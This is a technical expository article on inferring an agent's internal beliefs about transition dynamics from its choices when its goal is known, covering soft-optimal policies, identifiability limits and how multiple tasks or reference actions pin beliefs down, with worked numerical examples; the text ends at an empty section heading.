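# Inferring an agent's beliefs about dynamics from its actions when its goal is known

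## What it means to infer internal dynamics from actions

Inferring an agent's internal dynamics means estimating what the agent believes its actions will do, given its recorded actions and its known goal. Suppose a driver wants to stop at a white line on an icy road, but overestimates the tyres' grip, brakes too late, and slides over the line. An observer who knows the driver was aiming for the line can infer that the driver expected more grip than the road had, because the braking point would have been sensible on a road with more grip. An observer who instead assumed that the driver had judged the grip correctly would have to conclude that the driver wanted to stop beyond the line or did not much care where the car stopped.

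Clumsiness could also make the driver slide past the line. A single stop can't distinguish clumsiness from a mistaken belief about grip, but a series of stops can. A driver with an unsteady foot should stop short of the line about as often as past it, whereas one who overestimates the grip will go past it nearly every time. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, tested this contrast in monkeys that moved a computer cursor with their brain activity. The monkeys' errors might be noise that varied from trial to trial, or they might follow a pattern caused by a mismatch between how the cursor responded and how the monkey expected it to respond.

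People's beliefs about dynamics can also differ from the real dynamics. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite a classic finding that human judgments about thrown objects are closer to Aristotelian physics than to Newton's, because people ignore or underestimate inertia. Earlier methods for inferring what a person wants mostly attributed poor performance to random noise, particular planning biases or attitudes towards risk. Reddy and colleagues added mistaken beliefs about dynamics as another explanation, since an action that looks poor in the real world may be close to the best one under the dynamics the agent believes in.

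### States, actions and two sets of dynamics

Most of the methods describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The driver's state is the car's position and speed, and the actions are different pressures on the brake. The agent then receives a reward $R(s,a)$, a number that defines its goal. The driver's reward is high when the car is stopped at the line and low when it is stopped anywhere else. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state $s'$, and "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. The ice changes the transition probabilities because it affects how much speed the car is likely to lose when the driver brakes.

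The model also needs a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, to weight future rewards. A reward one step away is multiplied by $\gamma$, a reward two steps away by $\gamma^2$, and so on. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on.

This problem has two sets of transition probabilities, whereas textbook treatments have one. The real dynamics, $T^{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)$, determine what happens, and the internal dynamics, $T(s'\mid s,a)$, are the probabilities the agent uses to plan its actions. When the driver brakes hard at speed, the internal dynamics put most of the probability on the car slowing sharply, but the real dynamics put most of it on the car barely slowing.

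We can call $T$ a belief even if the agent couldn't put it into words and has no table of probabilities in its head. Golub and colleagues say they want a statistical representation of the animal's prior beliefs that can explain its errors, and they leave open where in the brain the corresponding computation happens.

### How the agent chooses

If the agent always took the best action, one slip would be impossible under every candidate belief, and no belief could then account for a realistic record. The usual remedy is a soft-optimal policy, under which better actions are more likely and worse ones still happen:

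$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the soft Q-value, the discounted return that the agent expects if it takes $a$ now and keeps choosing in the same soft way afterwards. The temperature $\sigma$ sets how random the choices are. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.25, and close to half the time at very high temperatures.

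The Q-values come from the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. The agent's beliefs about dynamics enter this model of choice only through these internal probabilities, and methods built on the model recover them by working back from the agent's actions to this sum. Reddy and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well, which moves the reward inside the sum. Golub and colleagues don't use Q-values. They assume that the monkey aims straight at the target from where it predicts the cursor to be, and look for the internal model that best fits its brain activity under that assumption.

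What remains is the soft value of a state, which is a log-sum of exponentials:

$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)$$

This is a smoothed maximum. With Q-values of 1 and 0, it is about 1.31 at a temperature of 1 and almost exactly 1, the true maximum, at a temperature of 0.25. It exceeds the maximum by more when more options are nearly equal or the temperature is higher.

Economists and computer scientists arrived at these equations separately and interpret them differently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. In the economists' version, small, passing influences that the observer cannot see affect the appeal of each action, and the agent always takes the best action given those influences. If the influences follow a bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution, the choices look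 to the observer like the soft-optimal policy, and $V(s)$ is the average value of the best option. In the computer scientists' version, the agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied, equal to $\sigma$ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. The dispute makes little practical difference for inferring beliefs, since both interpretations give the same choice probabilities.

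The definition is circular, since $Q$ depends on $V$ and $V$ on $Q$, but it has exactly one solution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) shows that each pass through the two equations shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeating the calculation from any starting guess therefore converges to that solution. Once the reward, the discount factor and the temperature are fixed, each candidate $T$ yields exactly one policy, though different choices of $T$ can yield the same policy.

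### Three directions of inference

An agent's goal, model of the world and policy are related, so two of them can be used to look for the third. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) draws the three cases as a triangle. Planning starts from a goal and a model and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a model and looks for the goal, as the first bystander did with the driver. In the third case, the policy and the goal are known and the model is not.

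Infants seem to do something similar. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reviews experiments in which babies of six to twelve months watched simple shapes move around a screen. Given any two of the environment, the action and the goal, the babies could infer the likely value of the third. When given the action and the goal, they inferred a fact about the environment, such as the presence of an obstacle. The explanation that the paper cites for this inference doesn't require a notion of belief.

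The third direction can have two targets. If the agent is known to be good at reaching its goals, its policy is evidence about the real dynamics, and the main theorem of Richens and colleagues covers this case. They also give a variant for an agent that acts nearly optimally according to its own model, whether or not it succeeds in the world. This variant recovers the agent's subjective model. Inferring internal dynamics belongs with the variant, because the interest is in cases like the driver on the ice, where the plan failed.

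*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives a small example in which an agent must choose between two treatments. A hidden two-valued variable determines which one works, and the agent's score depends on curing the patient. If the agent maximises its expected score and picks the first treatment, it must think that treatment is at least as likely to work as the other. If the agent could have had a different goal, such as choosing the cheaper treatment, we could not infer anything about its beliefs from the same choice. Even when the goal is known, we can infer from one choice only that the agent believes the first treatment has a probability of at least a half of working.

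### Why observed transitions are not enough

A recording of the driver contains many triples of state, action and next state. Standard software can fit transition probabilities to these triples, but the result estimates the real dynamics rather than the driver's beliefs about them, because each next state records where the car went on the ice and not where the driver expected it to go. With enough recordings, the fitted model would converge on the real dynamics even if the driver never stopped overrating the grip.

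The likelihood that Herman and colleagues write down makes the separation exact. Leaving aside the starting state, the log-probability of a demonstration, that is, a recorded sequence of states and actions, is a sum of two parts:

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;+\;\sum_t \log T^{\text{real}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The policy in the first part depends on the reward and the internal dynamics $T$, while the second part depends only on the real dynamics. Fitting a model to triples maximises the second part, which does not contain $T$. Estimating the agent's belief means holding the reward fixed and searching for the $T$ whose policy makes the observed actions most probable.

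An agent's actions can also be evidence about what it believes would happen in places it avoids. If a driver never takes the steep short cut to work, the recordings contain no transitions from that road, so an observer who has only the recordings can't learn its real dynamics. The avoidance is still evidence about what the driver thinks would happen there, provided the observer knows that the driver wants to arrive early. Herman and colleagues use such evidence to draw conclusions about unobserved transitions, although in their problem the reward is also unknown and they have to estimate it at the same time.

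### Where the methods come from

Psychologists ran planners backwards before anyone used the idea to recover dynamics. Baker and colleagues inferred the goals of cartoon agents in mazes and compared the results with people's guesses, but they assumed that the agents' beliefs matched the environment. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, dropped that assumption for a monkey steering a cursor with its brain activity, and estimated the animal's internal model from its control signals and the known targets. In education research, Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, treated a student's misconception as a wrong transition model and computed the probability of each of several candidates. A longer account, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), added two laboratory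 experiments and real-time feedback for learners. Reddy and colleagues then extended the approach to continuous states and nonlinear dynamics and tried it on people playing a video game. Economists were meanwhile working on the same problem under other names. They usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the internal dynamics equal the real ones, so that they can identify preferences from choices. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, dropped this assumption and estimated both beliefs and preferences from household survey data on women's decisions to work. The economists' task is easier when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust cite professional tennis, which Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) study in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*. A server plausibly gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so only beliefs about where to serve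 need to be estimated.

### Four assumptions

Nearly all of this work requires the observer to know the reward. A driver who is in a hurry and does not mind crossing the line will also brake late, and an observer who misjudges what the driver wants will wrongly conclude that the driver trusts the tyres. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle run with unknown rewards, but they found that this usually made the correct dynamics too hard to learn.

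The observer also has to know how the agent plans, because a driver who thinks only a moment ahead brakes late whatever they believe about ice. Smaller differences in planning can also lead the observer to infer a somewhat different belief from the same actions. For example, Rafferty and colleagues use the same exponential choice rule as above, but value the next state by averaging over the student's own noisy choices, without the entropy bonus.

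The agent's beliefs must also stay fixed while the data are collected. Reddy and colleagues defend this assumption for people who have had some practice with a machine but still find it unintuitive. An and colleagues simply impose it, which rules out learning. The assumption fits the driver poorly, since the driver presumably revises some beliefs before the car stops.

Finally, to tell whether the agent is mistaken, and in which direction, the observer must compare $T$ with the real dynamics $T^{\text{real}}$, which it must know or learn separately, for instance from the triples. Estimating $T$ from the actions does not require $T^{\text{real}}$, as long as the other assumptions hold.

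## How choices constrain believed transition probabilities

An observer who sees how often an agent takes each of two actions in a state can work out how much better the agent thinks one is than the other. Under the soft-optimal policy, the probabilities of all the actions in a state have the same denominator, which cancels when the observer divides one probability by another. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and multiplying by the temperature leaves the difference between two Q-values:

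$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$$

The soft Bellman equation splits each Q-value into an immediate reward and a discounted expectation, which gives

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=R(s,a)-R(s,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,b)\big]V(s')$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of $a$ against $b$, scaled by the temperature. It equals the difference in reward plus the discounted difference between the values the agent expects to reach. An observer who knows the rewards, the temperature and the discount factor can solve for the difference in expected values.

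As Rawat and Rust point out, choice probabilities determine only the differences between Q-values, not their levels. A commuter who thinks every road out of town is clear therefore chooses among them exactly as one who thinks every road has a ten-minute delay. But believing the roads are clear raises the value the commuter assigns to being in town, so it may still affect an earlier choice, such as whether to drive into town at all.

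### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option that pays 4 and a risky one that pays either 10 or nothing. The agent believes that the risky option pays out with probability $p$. Each payment comes at once and ends the task, so there is no discounting and no later value to consider. The safe option is then worth 4 to the agent and the risky one $10p$, and the log-odds equation becomes

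$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(\text{risky})}{\pi(\text{safe})}=10p-4$$

If the temperature is 1 and the agent picks the risky option 73.1% of the time, the log odds of that choice are $\ln(0.731/0.269) \approx 1$. Solving $10p-4=1$ gives $p=0.5$, the agent's believed probability of a payout. If the real probability is 0.3, the agent is too optimistic. With 100 observed choices, the standard error of the estimate of $p$ is about 0.02.

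The safe option is a reference action here, meaning that the observer assumes the agent's beliefs about its consequences are correct. Without that assumption, the calculation has two unknowns. An agent who believed the safe option had only a 50% chance of yielding its reward would value it at 2, and the same 73.1% would then imply that $p$ is 0.3.

The observer can hardly test the model of choice with this task alone, because almost any behaviour would yield an estimate that looks reasonable. Any share of risky choices between about 1.8% and 99.8% corresponds to some $p$ between 0 and 1.

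### Different beliefs with the same expected value

What the observer recovers is an expected value, and many distributions over next states have the same one. Suppose the risky option could also pay 5. An agent who was certain of getting 5 would value the option exactly as much as one who expected 10 or nothing with equal probability, and the two would make the same choices. (An agent who disliked risk would treat the two cases differently, but then the payments would no longer measure what the agent wanted.)

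The same thing happens in longer tasks. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one goal and no randomness, in which the value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal. An observer can infer from a move's Q-value whether the move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of several equally distant squares the agent would land on.

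If the agent believes that each action leads to one particular state with certainty, and no two states have the same value, the expected value of the next state is enough alone to identify it. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) uses this to recover dynamics from a trained agent's Q-values. The method subtracts the reward from the Q-value, divides by the discount factor and looks up the state with the resulting value. In a small test environment, it identified every next state correctly when the values were precise. It also tolerates errors of up to roughly a quarter of the smallest gap between two states' values, if the discount factor is close to one. When several states share a value, the method can only narrow the next state to that set. However, it requires the Q-values themselves, and an observer who sees only choices has only the differences between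 them.

The values of later states also depend on what the agent believes. Suppose the risky option has two stages, and the agent believes it will get through the first with probability $p_1$ and then win 10 with probability $p_2$. The option is worth $10p_1p_2$, so the observer can infer only the product from the choice at the entrance. A product of 0.5 could mean that the agent is certain it will get through the first stage and gives the second an even chance, or the reverse, or that it puts each at about 0.71. A choice in one state can therefore be evidence about transitions several steps away, but the observer can't tell from it which of them the agent has misjudged.

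### When the temperature is unknown

The single-stage example gave $p=0.5$ because the observer knew that the temperature was 1. If the observer doesn't know the temperature, the same 73.1% choice rate fits every combination of belief and temperature that satisfies $10p-4=\sigma$, because a less noisy agent with a mild preference behaves the same way as a noisier agent with a strong one. A temperature of 0.5 implies a belief of 0.45, a temperature of 2 implies 0.6, and a temperature of 6 implies certainty that the risky option will succeed.

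The observer can still infer that $p$ is above 0.4, because the agent prefers the risky option at every temperature on the line. If the agent had chosen each option half the time, $p$ would have been exactly 0.4 at any temperature.

A second task can determine both $p$ and the temperature $\sigma$. Suppose the safe payment rises to 6 and the agent takes the risky option 26.9% of the time. The log-odds are then $-1$, so $10p-6=-\sigma$. Subtracting this equation from the first gives $2=2\sigma$, so the temperature is 1 and $p$ is again 0.5. In effect, the observer measures the temperature by changing a known payment by 2 and seeing how much the choice frequency changes. This works only if the agent has the same belief and the same temperature in both tasks.

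Temperature is one part of a wider assumption about why choices vary. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) builds on an earlier proof that an observer can turn choice probabilities into value differences for any given distribution of the passing influences on the agent. It also shows that the observer cannot infer this distribution from choices and so has to fix it in advance. (In the paper's problem, the preferences are unknown and the agent's beliefs are correct, but the step from choices to value differences is the same.) The shape of the distribution matters little in the example above. Replacing the extreme value distribution with normal distributions of the same spread would move the estimate from 0.50 to 0.51. The spread matters much more, as the line of answers shows.

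### Counting what one task leaves open

In a larger environment, the observer has many more beliefs to estimate. With $S$ states, the agent's belief about one action in one state consists of $S$ probabilities that sum to one, so $S-1$ of them are free. With $A$ actions in each state, the internal dynamics contain $SA(S-1)$ unknown numbers. The policy has $A-1$ free choice probabilities in each state, or $S(A-1)$ in total. For 3 states and 2 actions, there are 12 unknowns and 3 observed quantities. Reddy and colleagues tested their method in a grid world with 49 squares and 4 moves, which gives 9,408 unknowns and 147 observed quantities.

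More demonstrations of the same task would not help, because they would only make the estimates of the same 3 choice probabilities more precise. Typically, a nine-dimensional family of beliefs fits those 3 numbers exactly, even when the observer knows the reward, the temperature and the discount factor. Adding actions does not remove this ambiguity either, because each action brings its own unknowns, and there are always more than $S-1$ unknowns for every observed quantity.

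Even knowing the agent's Q-values would usually not be enough to determine its believed transition probabilities. Letcher and colleagues write the Bellman equation as a set of linear equations in these probabilities, with one equation per goal for each action in each state. A single goal therefore gives one equation for the $S-1$ unknowns of each action in each state, where $S$ is the number of states, which is enough only if there are two states. For this reason, they describe a model that satisfies the equations as one possible belief of the agent.

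The count, however, allows for any possible belief, which is rarely a sensible starting point. The driver on the ice probably understands steering and knows where the line is, and is wrong about only one number, the grip of the tyres. With one unknown, a few braking points may be enough to infer it. Much of the applied work relies on such restrictions. Rawat and Rust note that the study of tennis servers also needed restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), An and colleagues assume in one version of their model that people have correct expectations about one of the variables. The alternative to restricting beliefs is to observe the agent pursuing several goals.

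### A fit that ignores the map

Reddy and colleagues warn that this freedom can have an extreme result when all the demonstrations come from one task. The fitted dynamics may predict that every action, from any state, leads to the best possible next state for that task, such as the target in a navigation task.

Taken literally, that fit would not explain the user's actions. The reward in the grid world depends on where the user goes, with a bonus for hitting the target and a penalty for leaving the grid. If the user believed that all four moves led straight to the target, all four would be equally good, and the log-odds equation would give each a probability of 25%. A user with that belief would be very unlikely to press mostly one key, so a method that looks for the dynamics under which the observed actions are most probable would instead choose almost any belief that favoured that key.

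The trouble Reddy and colleagues describe does arise from a slightly different belief, in which the key the user usually presses is more likely than the others to lead to the target. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, leaving the grid is worth 0, either one ends the task, and the temperature is 1. In some square, the user presses "up" 85% of the time and each of the other keys 5% of the time. The log-odds of "up" against any other key are 2.83, so the user must think that "up" is worth 2.83 more. One belief that fits exactly is that "up" jumps straight to the target with probability 0.783, each other key does so with probability 0.5, and the user otherwise falls off the grid. The observer can invent similar numbers for every square, and the resulting dynamics reproduce the choice probabilities perfectly but contain no information about which squares are next to each other. Demonstrations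 with the target in other places would count against this belief, because a user who held it would have no reason to press different keys when the target moved.

A good fit is therefore weak evidence of what the agent believed when the observer has allowed any belief at all. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves a related result about agents that pursue a set of goals. Whenever an agent's policy falls short of a given standard in the real environment, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy meets that standard. For the driver on the ice, a road with more grip is such an environment, and the driver did believe the road was like that. But since such an environment always exists, finding one does not show that the agent believed in it.

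### Impatience and expected endings

The log-odds equation multiplies the believed transition probabilities by the discount factor, so an observer who does not know how patient the agent is can mistake impatience for pessimism. If the prize of 10 in the first example arrived one step later, the observer would learn only the product $\gamma p$. If that product were 0.5, the believed probability $p$ would be about 0.56 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 0.63 with a discount factor of 0.8.

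For one kind of belief the two explanations are perfectly interchangeable. Suppose the agent thinks that the task has a probability $e$ of ending at each step, after which there will be no more rewards and no more choices. The ended state is worth nothing, so the belief multiplies the expected future value by $1-e$:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma(1-e)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $T$ describes where the agent expects to go if the task continues. An agent with a discount factor of 0.90 who expects the task never to end has the same Q-values as one with a discount factor of 0.95 who expects it to end with probability 5.3% at each step, because $0.95\times(1-0.053)\approx 0.90$. Both would value a prize of 10 that is ten steps away at about 3.5. The second agent is more patient but thinks the task may end before it gets the prize.

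Extra tasks usually can't distinguish these two agents, because the equation is the same for every reward function that gives zero reward once the task has ended. The observer would need a task in which the ending itself brought a reward or penalty, which the second agent would take into account and the first would ignore.

Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences. Magnac and Thesmar recall an earlier proof that the choices of people who plan ahead can always be explained by a model of people who care only about the present, provided the economist is free to change what those people want. When the reward is known, the economist can't make that change. An agent who repeatedly gives up a reward now to get a larger one later therefore cannot have a discount factor of zero, although a range of higher discount factors may still fit. Magnac and Thesmar also show how to estimate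 the discount factor by comparing situations that are equally attractive in the present but have different prospects. Their proof assumes that people's expectations are correct, so it does not directly apply to an agent whose beliefs are being inferred.

### Agents that never choose the worse option

Exact estimates of $p$ were possible in the first example because the agent sometimes chose the option it thought was worse. At a temperature close to zero, such choices disappear. The observer then learns which action the agent thinks is better, but has no measure of how much better. In place of the log-odds equation there is an inequality for each action $b$ that the agent could have taken instead of $a$:

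$$R(s,a)-R(s,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,b)\big]V(s')\ge 0$$

Suppose the agent believes a risky option pays 10 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and its goal is to maximize its expected payoff. If it always takes the risky option when the safe one pays 4, then $p$ is at least 0.4. If it always takes the safe option when that pays 6, then $p$ is at most 0.6. Agents with beliefs of 0.41 and 0.59 would make the same choices in both cases. Economists call this set identification, because the data narrow the answer down to a set of beliefs rather than a single one. An agent that occasionally slips reveals more about its beliefs than one that never does, because how often it slips depends on how much it expects to lose by slipping.

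Real records can look perfectly consistent even when the agent occasionally errs. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with a belief of 0.5 would take the safe payment of 4 about once in 22,000 choices. An observer with a few hundred choices would almost certainly see no errors, and could infer little more than the inequality.

The inequalities can be consistent with many different beliefs. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) gives an example with two states and two actions in which the reward depends only on the current state. If one state is worth more than the other, the best action is always the one more likely to lead there. If an agent takes action $b$ in both states, an observer can infer that the agent thinks $b$ is more likely to lead to the better state, but not how likely. The agent's beliefs consist of four probabilities, and a quarter of all possible combinations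 are compatible with these choices. Batra's example compares two models. Under the first, $b$ leads to the better state with probability 0.6 from one state and 0.5 from the other. Under the second, the probability is 0.5 from both.

Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, narrow the set of possible transition probabilities by assuming a margin. They use the decisions of doctors who are nearly always right to learn how patients really respond to treatment, but the same inequalities apply to a doctor's beliefs. Every treatment the doctor uses in a given condition must be at least $\epsilon$ better than every treatment the doctor avoids, and the treatments the doctor uses must be within $\epsilon$ of each other. With a margin of 1, an agent that always prefers the risky option to a safe 4 must have a belief of at least 0.5, compared with 0.4 under the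 plain inequality. An agent that uses both options must have a belief between 0.3 and 0.5. These bounds depend on the margin, which the observer chooses.

Even with the margin, infinitely many transition models satisfy the constraints, so Benac and colleagues estimate a probability distribution over these models, using the observed transitions to weight them. A large set of constraints still helps narrow down the models. When Benac and colleagues drew models at random from a distribution based on the observed transitions alone, nearly all broke at least one constraint.

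The set of beliefs consistent with the agent's choices can also be non-convex, meaning that the average of two beliefs in the set may fall outside it. *Inverse Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities* (Ghatrani and Ghate, 2023) studies how to find transition probabilities that make a given policy optimal, and shows that the problem is non-convex and bilinear, meaning that it involves products of unknowns. In the two-stage gamble, suppose the agent always chooses a safe payment of 4 instead. It might be certain of the first stage and give the second a probability of 0.3, or the reverse, since either belief makes the gamble worth only 3. The average of these beliefs gives each stage a probability of 0.65, which makes the gamble worth about 4.2, so an agent who held that belief would have gambled. An observer who summarises the possible beliefs by their average can therefore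 end up with a belief that contradicts the agent's choices.

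## Which extra information identifies the internal dynamics

An observer can learn more about an agent's beliefs by watching it pursue several known goals, provided its beliefs stay the same. Suppose the risky option from the earlier examples can end in three ways, A, B or C. In the first task, A is worth 10 and the other endings are worth 0. In the second, B is worth 10 and the others are worth 0. The safe option is worth 4 in both tasks, and the temperature is 1. If the agent takes the risky option 73.1% of the time in the first task and 26.9% of the time in the second, the log-odds are 1 and −1, so it values the risky option at 5 in the first task and 3 in the second. It must then give A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for C.

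Two tasks are enough here because the three probabilities sum to one, so any two determine the third. A third task in which only C is rewarded would add nothing about the agent's beliefs, but it would test the model of choice, which now predicts that the agent will take the risky option 11.9% of the time.

The value of each ending in this example is its reward. In a longer task, the value of a state depends on what the agent believes it can do from there, so the observer has to infer the values as well as the probabilities.

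### A reference action gives the value of every state

Suppose one action $b$, such as waiting, is a reference action in every state, so the observer already knows what the agent believes about its consequences. Under the soft-optimal policy, the Q-value of any action equals the value of the state plus $\sigma$ times the log-probability of choosing that action. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation for $b$ in task $k$ gives

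$$V_k(s)=R_k(s,b)-\sigma\log\pi_k(b\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,b)\,V_k(s')$$

The observer knows everything in this equation except the values. Each of the $S$ states has one such equation, and the equations have exactly one solution because the discount factor is below one. The observer can therefore compute each task's whole value function from how often the agent takes the reference action. Economists use a similar step to infer preferences. Rawat and Rust describe the version in which beliefs are known and each state has an "anchor action" with a known reward.

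With the values in hand, the observer can turn to any other action $a$:

$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')=\frac{V_k(s)+\sigma\log\pi_k(a\mid s)-R_k(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

The right-hand side is known, so each task contributes one linear equation for the $S$ believed probabilities. The probabilities also sum to one, so $S-1$ tasks are enough to determine them.

The tasks' value functions must be linearly independent up to constants, meaning that no weighted sum of them, except the one with all weights zero, is constant across states. Adding 1 to every reward, for example, does not create a useful new task, because it raises every value by the same amount and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Tasks with goals close together may meet this condition and still be of little use, because their value functions are nearly the same and small errors in the choice frequencies become large errors in the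 estimated beliefs.

The reverse problem, inferring the reward when the dynamics are known, has a similar structure. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from an agent's policies under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) extends this to any number of experts who share a reward but face different dynamics. Two environments can be enough to identify a reward because it has only one number for each state and action, while the internal dynamics have $S-1$ numbers for each state and action.

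### What no number of tasks can settle

Without a reference action, some beliefs remain indistinguishable however many tasks the agent performs. For example, one player of a board game might think that every move, from any square, carries a 10% chance of being sent to prison, while another thinks that every move carries a 5% chance of prison and a 5% chance of the garden. They agree about everything else. Neither player's choices affect these chances, so they play identically.

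To see why, let $c$ be a list of numbers, one for each state, that sum to zero, and add it to every believed next-state distribution:

$$T'(s'\mid s,a)=T(s'\mid s,a)+c(s')$$

In a task where the reward depends on the state and the action, the expected value of the next state changes by $\sum_{s'}c(s')V(s')$, whatever the state or action. This change recurs at every later step, with discounting, so every Q-value in the task moves by

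$$\kappa=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s'}c(s')\,V(s')$$

If the garden is worth 10, prison is worth 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, moving 5% of the probability from prison to the garden raises every Q-value by 4.5. The increase differs between tasks, but within a task it is the same for every state and action, so the agent's choices don't change.

This shift is often impossible because probabilities can't be negative. Since $c$ sums to zero, it must lower the probability of at least one next state, and it must lower the probability of that same state after every action in every state. The shift is therefore possible only if the agent believes that some state can follow every action in every state. If a player thinks that moves lead only to adjacent squares on a large board, no common shift is possible, because no square can be reached in one move from every square.

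However, the common shift is only a special case of a larger ambiguity. Write $T_a$ for the table of believed probabilities under action $a$, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. For every action, the soft Bellman equation can be rearranged as

$$(I-\gamma T_a)\,V=R_a-\sigma\log\pi_a$$

The right-hand side contains only rewards and choice probabilities. Let $M$ be any invertible matrix whose rows sum to one. Replacing $I-\gamma T_a$ with $(I-\gamma T_a)M$ for every action, and $V$ with $M^{-1}V$, leaves the left-hand side unchanged, so the new beliefs fit the same rewards and choices. Because $M$ does not depend on the task, the new beliefs also reproduce the agent's choices in every task the observer might add. The only restriction is that the new transition probabilities must not be negative.

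For example, suppose a commuter changes trains at a junction and has a discount factor of 0.9. They believe that every action at the junction gives them at least a 10% chance of reaching the centre at the next step and no chance of being stuck. They would make the same choices if they believed instead that, for every action at the junction, the chance of reaching the centre was 10 percentage points lower and the chance of being stuck was 10%, and that 9% of trips to the junction ran straight through to the centre. The possible delay and the possible through train cancel out in every task whose reward depends on the state and the action.

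The matrix $M$ has $S(S-1)$ free parameters, as many as the agent's beliefs about one action. This is why knowing those beliefs in advance was enough to solve the problem.

The ambiguity disappears without a reference action if, for every state and every possible next state, the agent thinks that at least one action cannot lead from the first to the second. To prove this, let $N=M-I$, so that the rows of $N$ sum to zero and the new beliefs are $T'_a=T_a-\frac{1}{\gamma}(I-\gamma T_a)N$. If $N$ is not zero, it has a column $s'$ whose largest entry is positive. Let $s$ be that entry's row, and choose an action that the agent thinks can't lead from $s$ to $s'$. The new probability of that transition is at most $(1-1/\gamma)N(s,s')$, which is negative, so $N$ must be zero. A player who thinks each arrow key leads to one particular square satisfies the condition. The proof doesn't cover a player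 who thinks that any key press may fail and leave them where they are, because this belief violates the condition.

### How many tasks are needed

These results give a minimum number of tasks when the agent's beliefs are unrestricted. The grid in the experiment by Reddy and colleagues has 49 squares and 4 moves. With one move as the reference action, each of the other three has 48 free probabilities in each square. Each task gives one equation for those 48 probabilities, so the observer needs at least 48 tasks.

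Without a reference action, any beliefs that fit 48 tasks with independent value functions are related to the true ones by a matrix $M$ and therefore fit every further task as well. Further tasks leave 2,352 of the 9,408 unknown numbers undetermined, unless the restriction on negative probabilities determines them. Dividing the 9,408 unknowns by the 147 choice frequencies that each task supplies gives 64 tasks, or $A(S-1)/(A-1)$ in general, but this would be the minimum only if every task supplied independent information. Tasks beyond the 48th still help reduce sampling error, and they can test the model because the first 48 predict the agent's choices in all the others.

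Few applications could collect 48 tasks from one person, but people's beliefs are usually simpler than those that require so many. Letcher and colleagues prove that if an action can lead to at most $N$ next states, and the observer knows which ones, then $N-1$ tasks are enough for almost all rewards. If the observer knows only the limit $N$, then $2N-1$ tasks are enough. They assume that the observer has the agent's Q-values, which a reference action provides. A player on the grid who expects to land on a neighbouring square or stay put has at most five possible next squares. Four tasks are then enough if the observer knows which squares the player considers possible, and nine are enough if the observer knows only that there are at most five.

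If the agent believes the dynamics are deterministic, one task is enough to identify those beliefs unless some states have equal values. Letcher and colleagues show that almost every reward function avoids such ties, so an observer can break them by adding small random numbers to the rewards.

Observing an agent under different discount factors does not generally replace observing it with different goals. Letcher and colleagues construct environments with four or more states that an observer can't identify from a single goal, even with the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor. Varying the discount factor helps more when inferring rewards, which Cao and colleagues recover from an agent's policies under two different discount factors.

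### Choices that change as a deadline approaches

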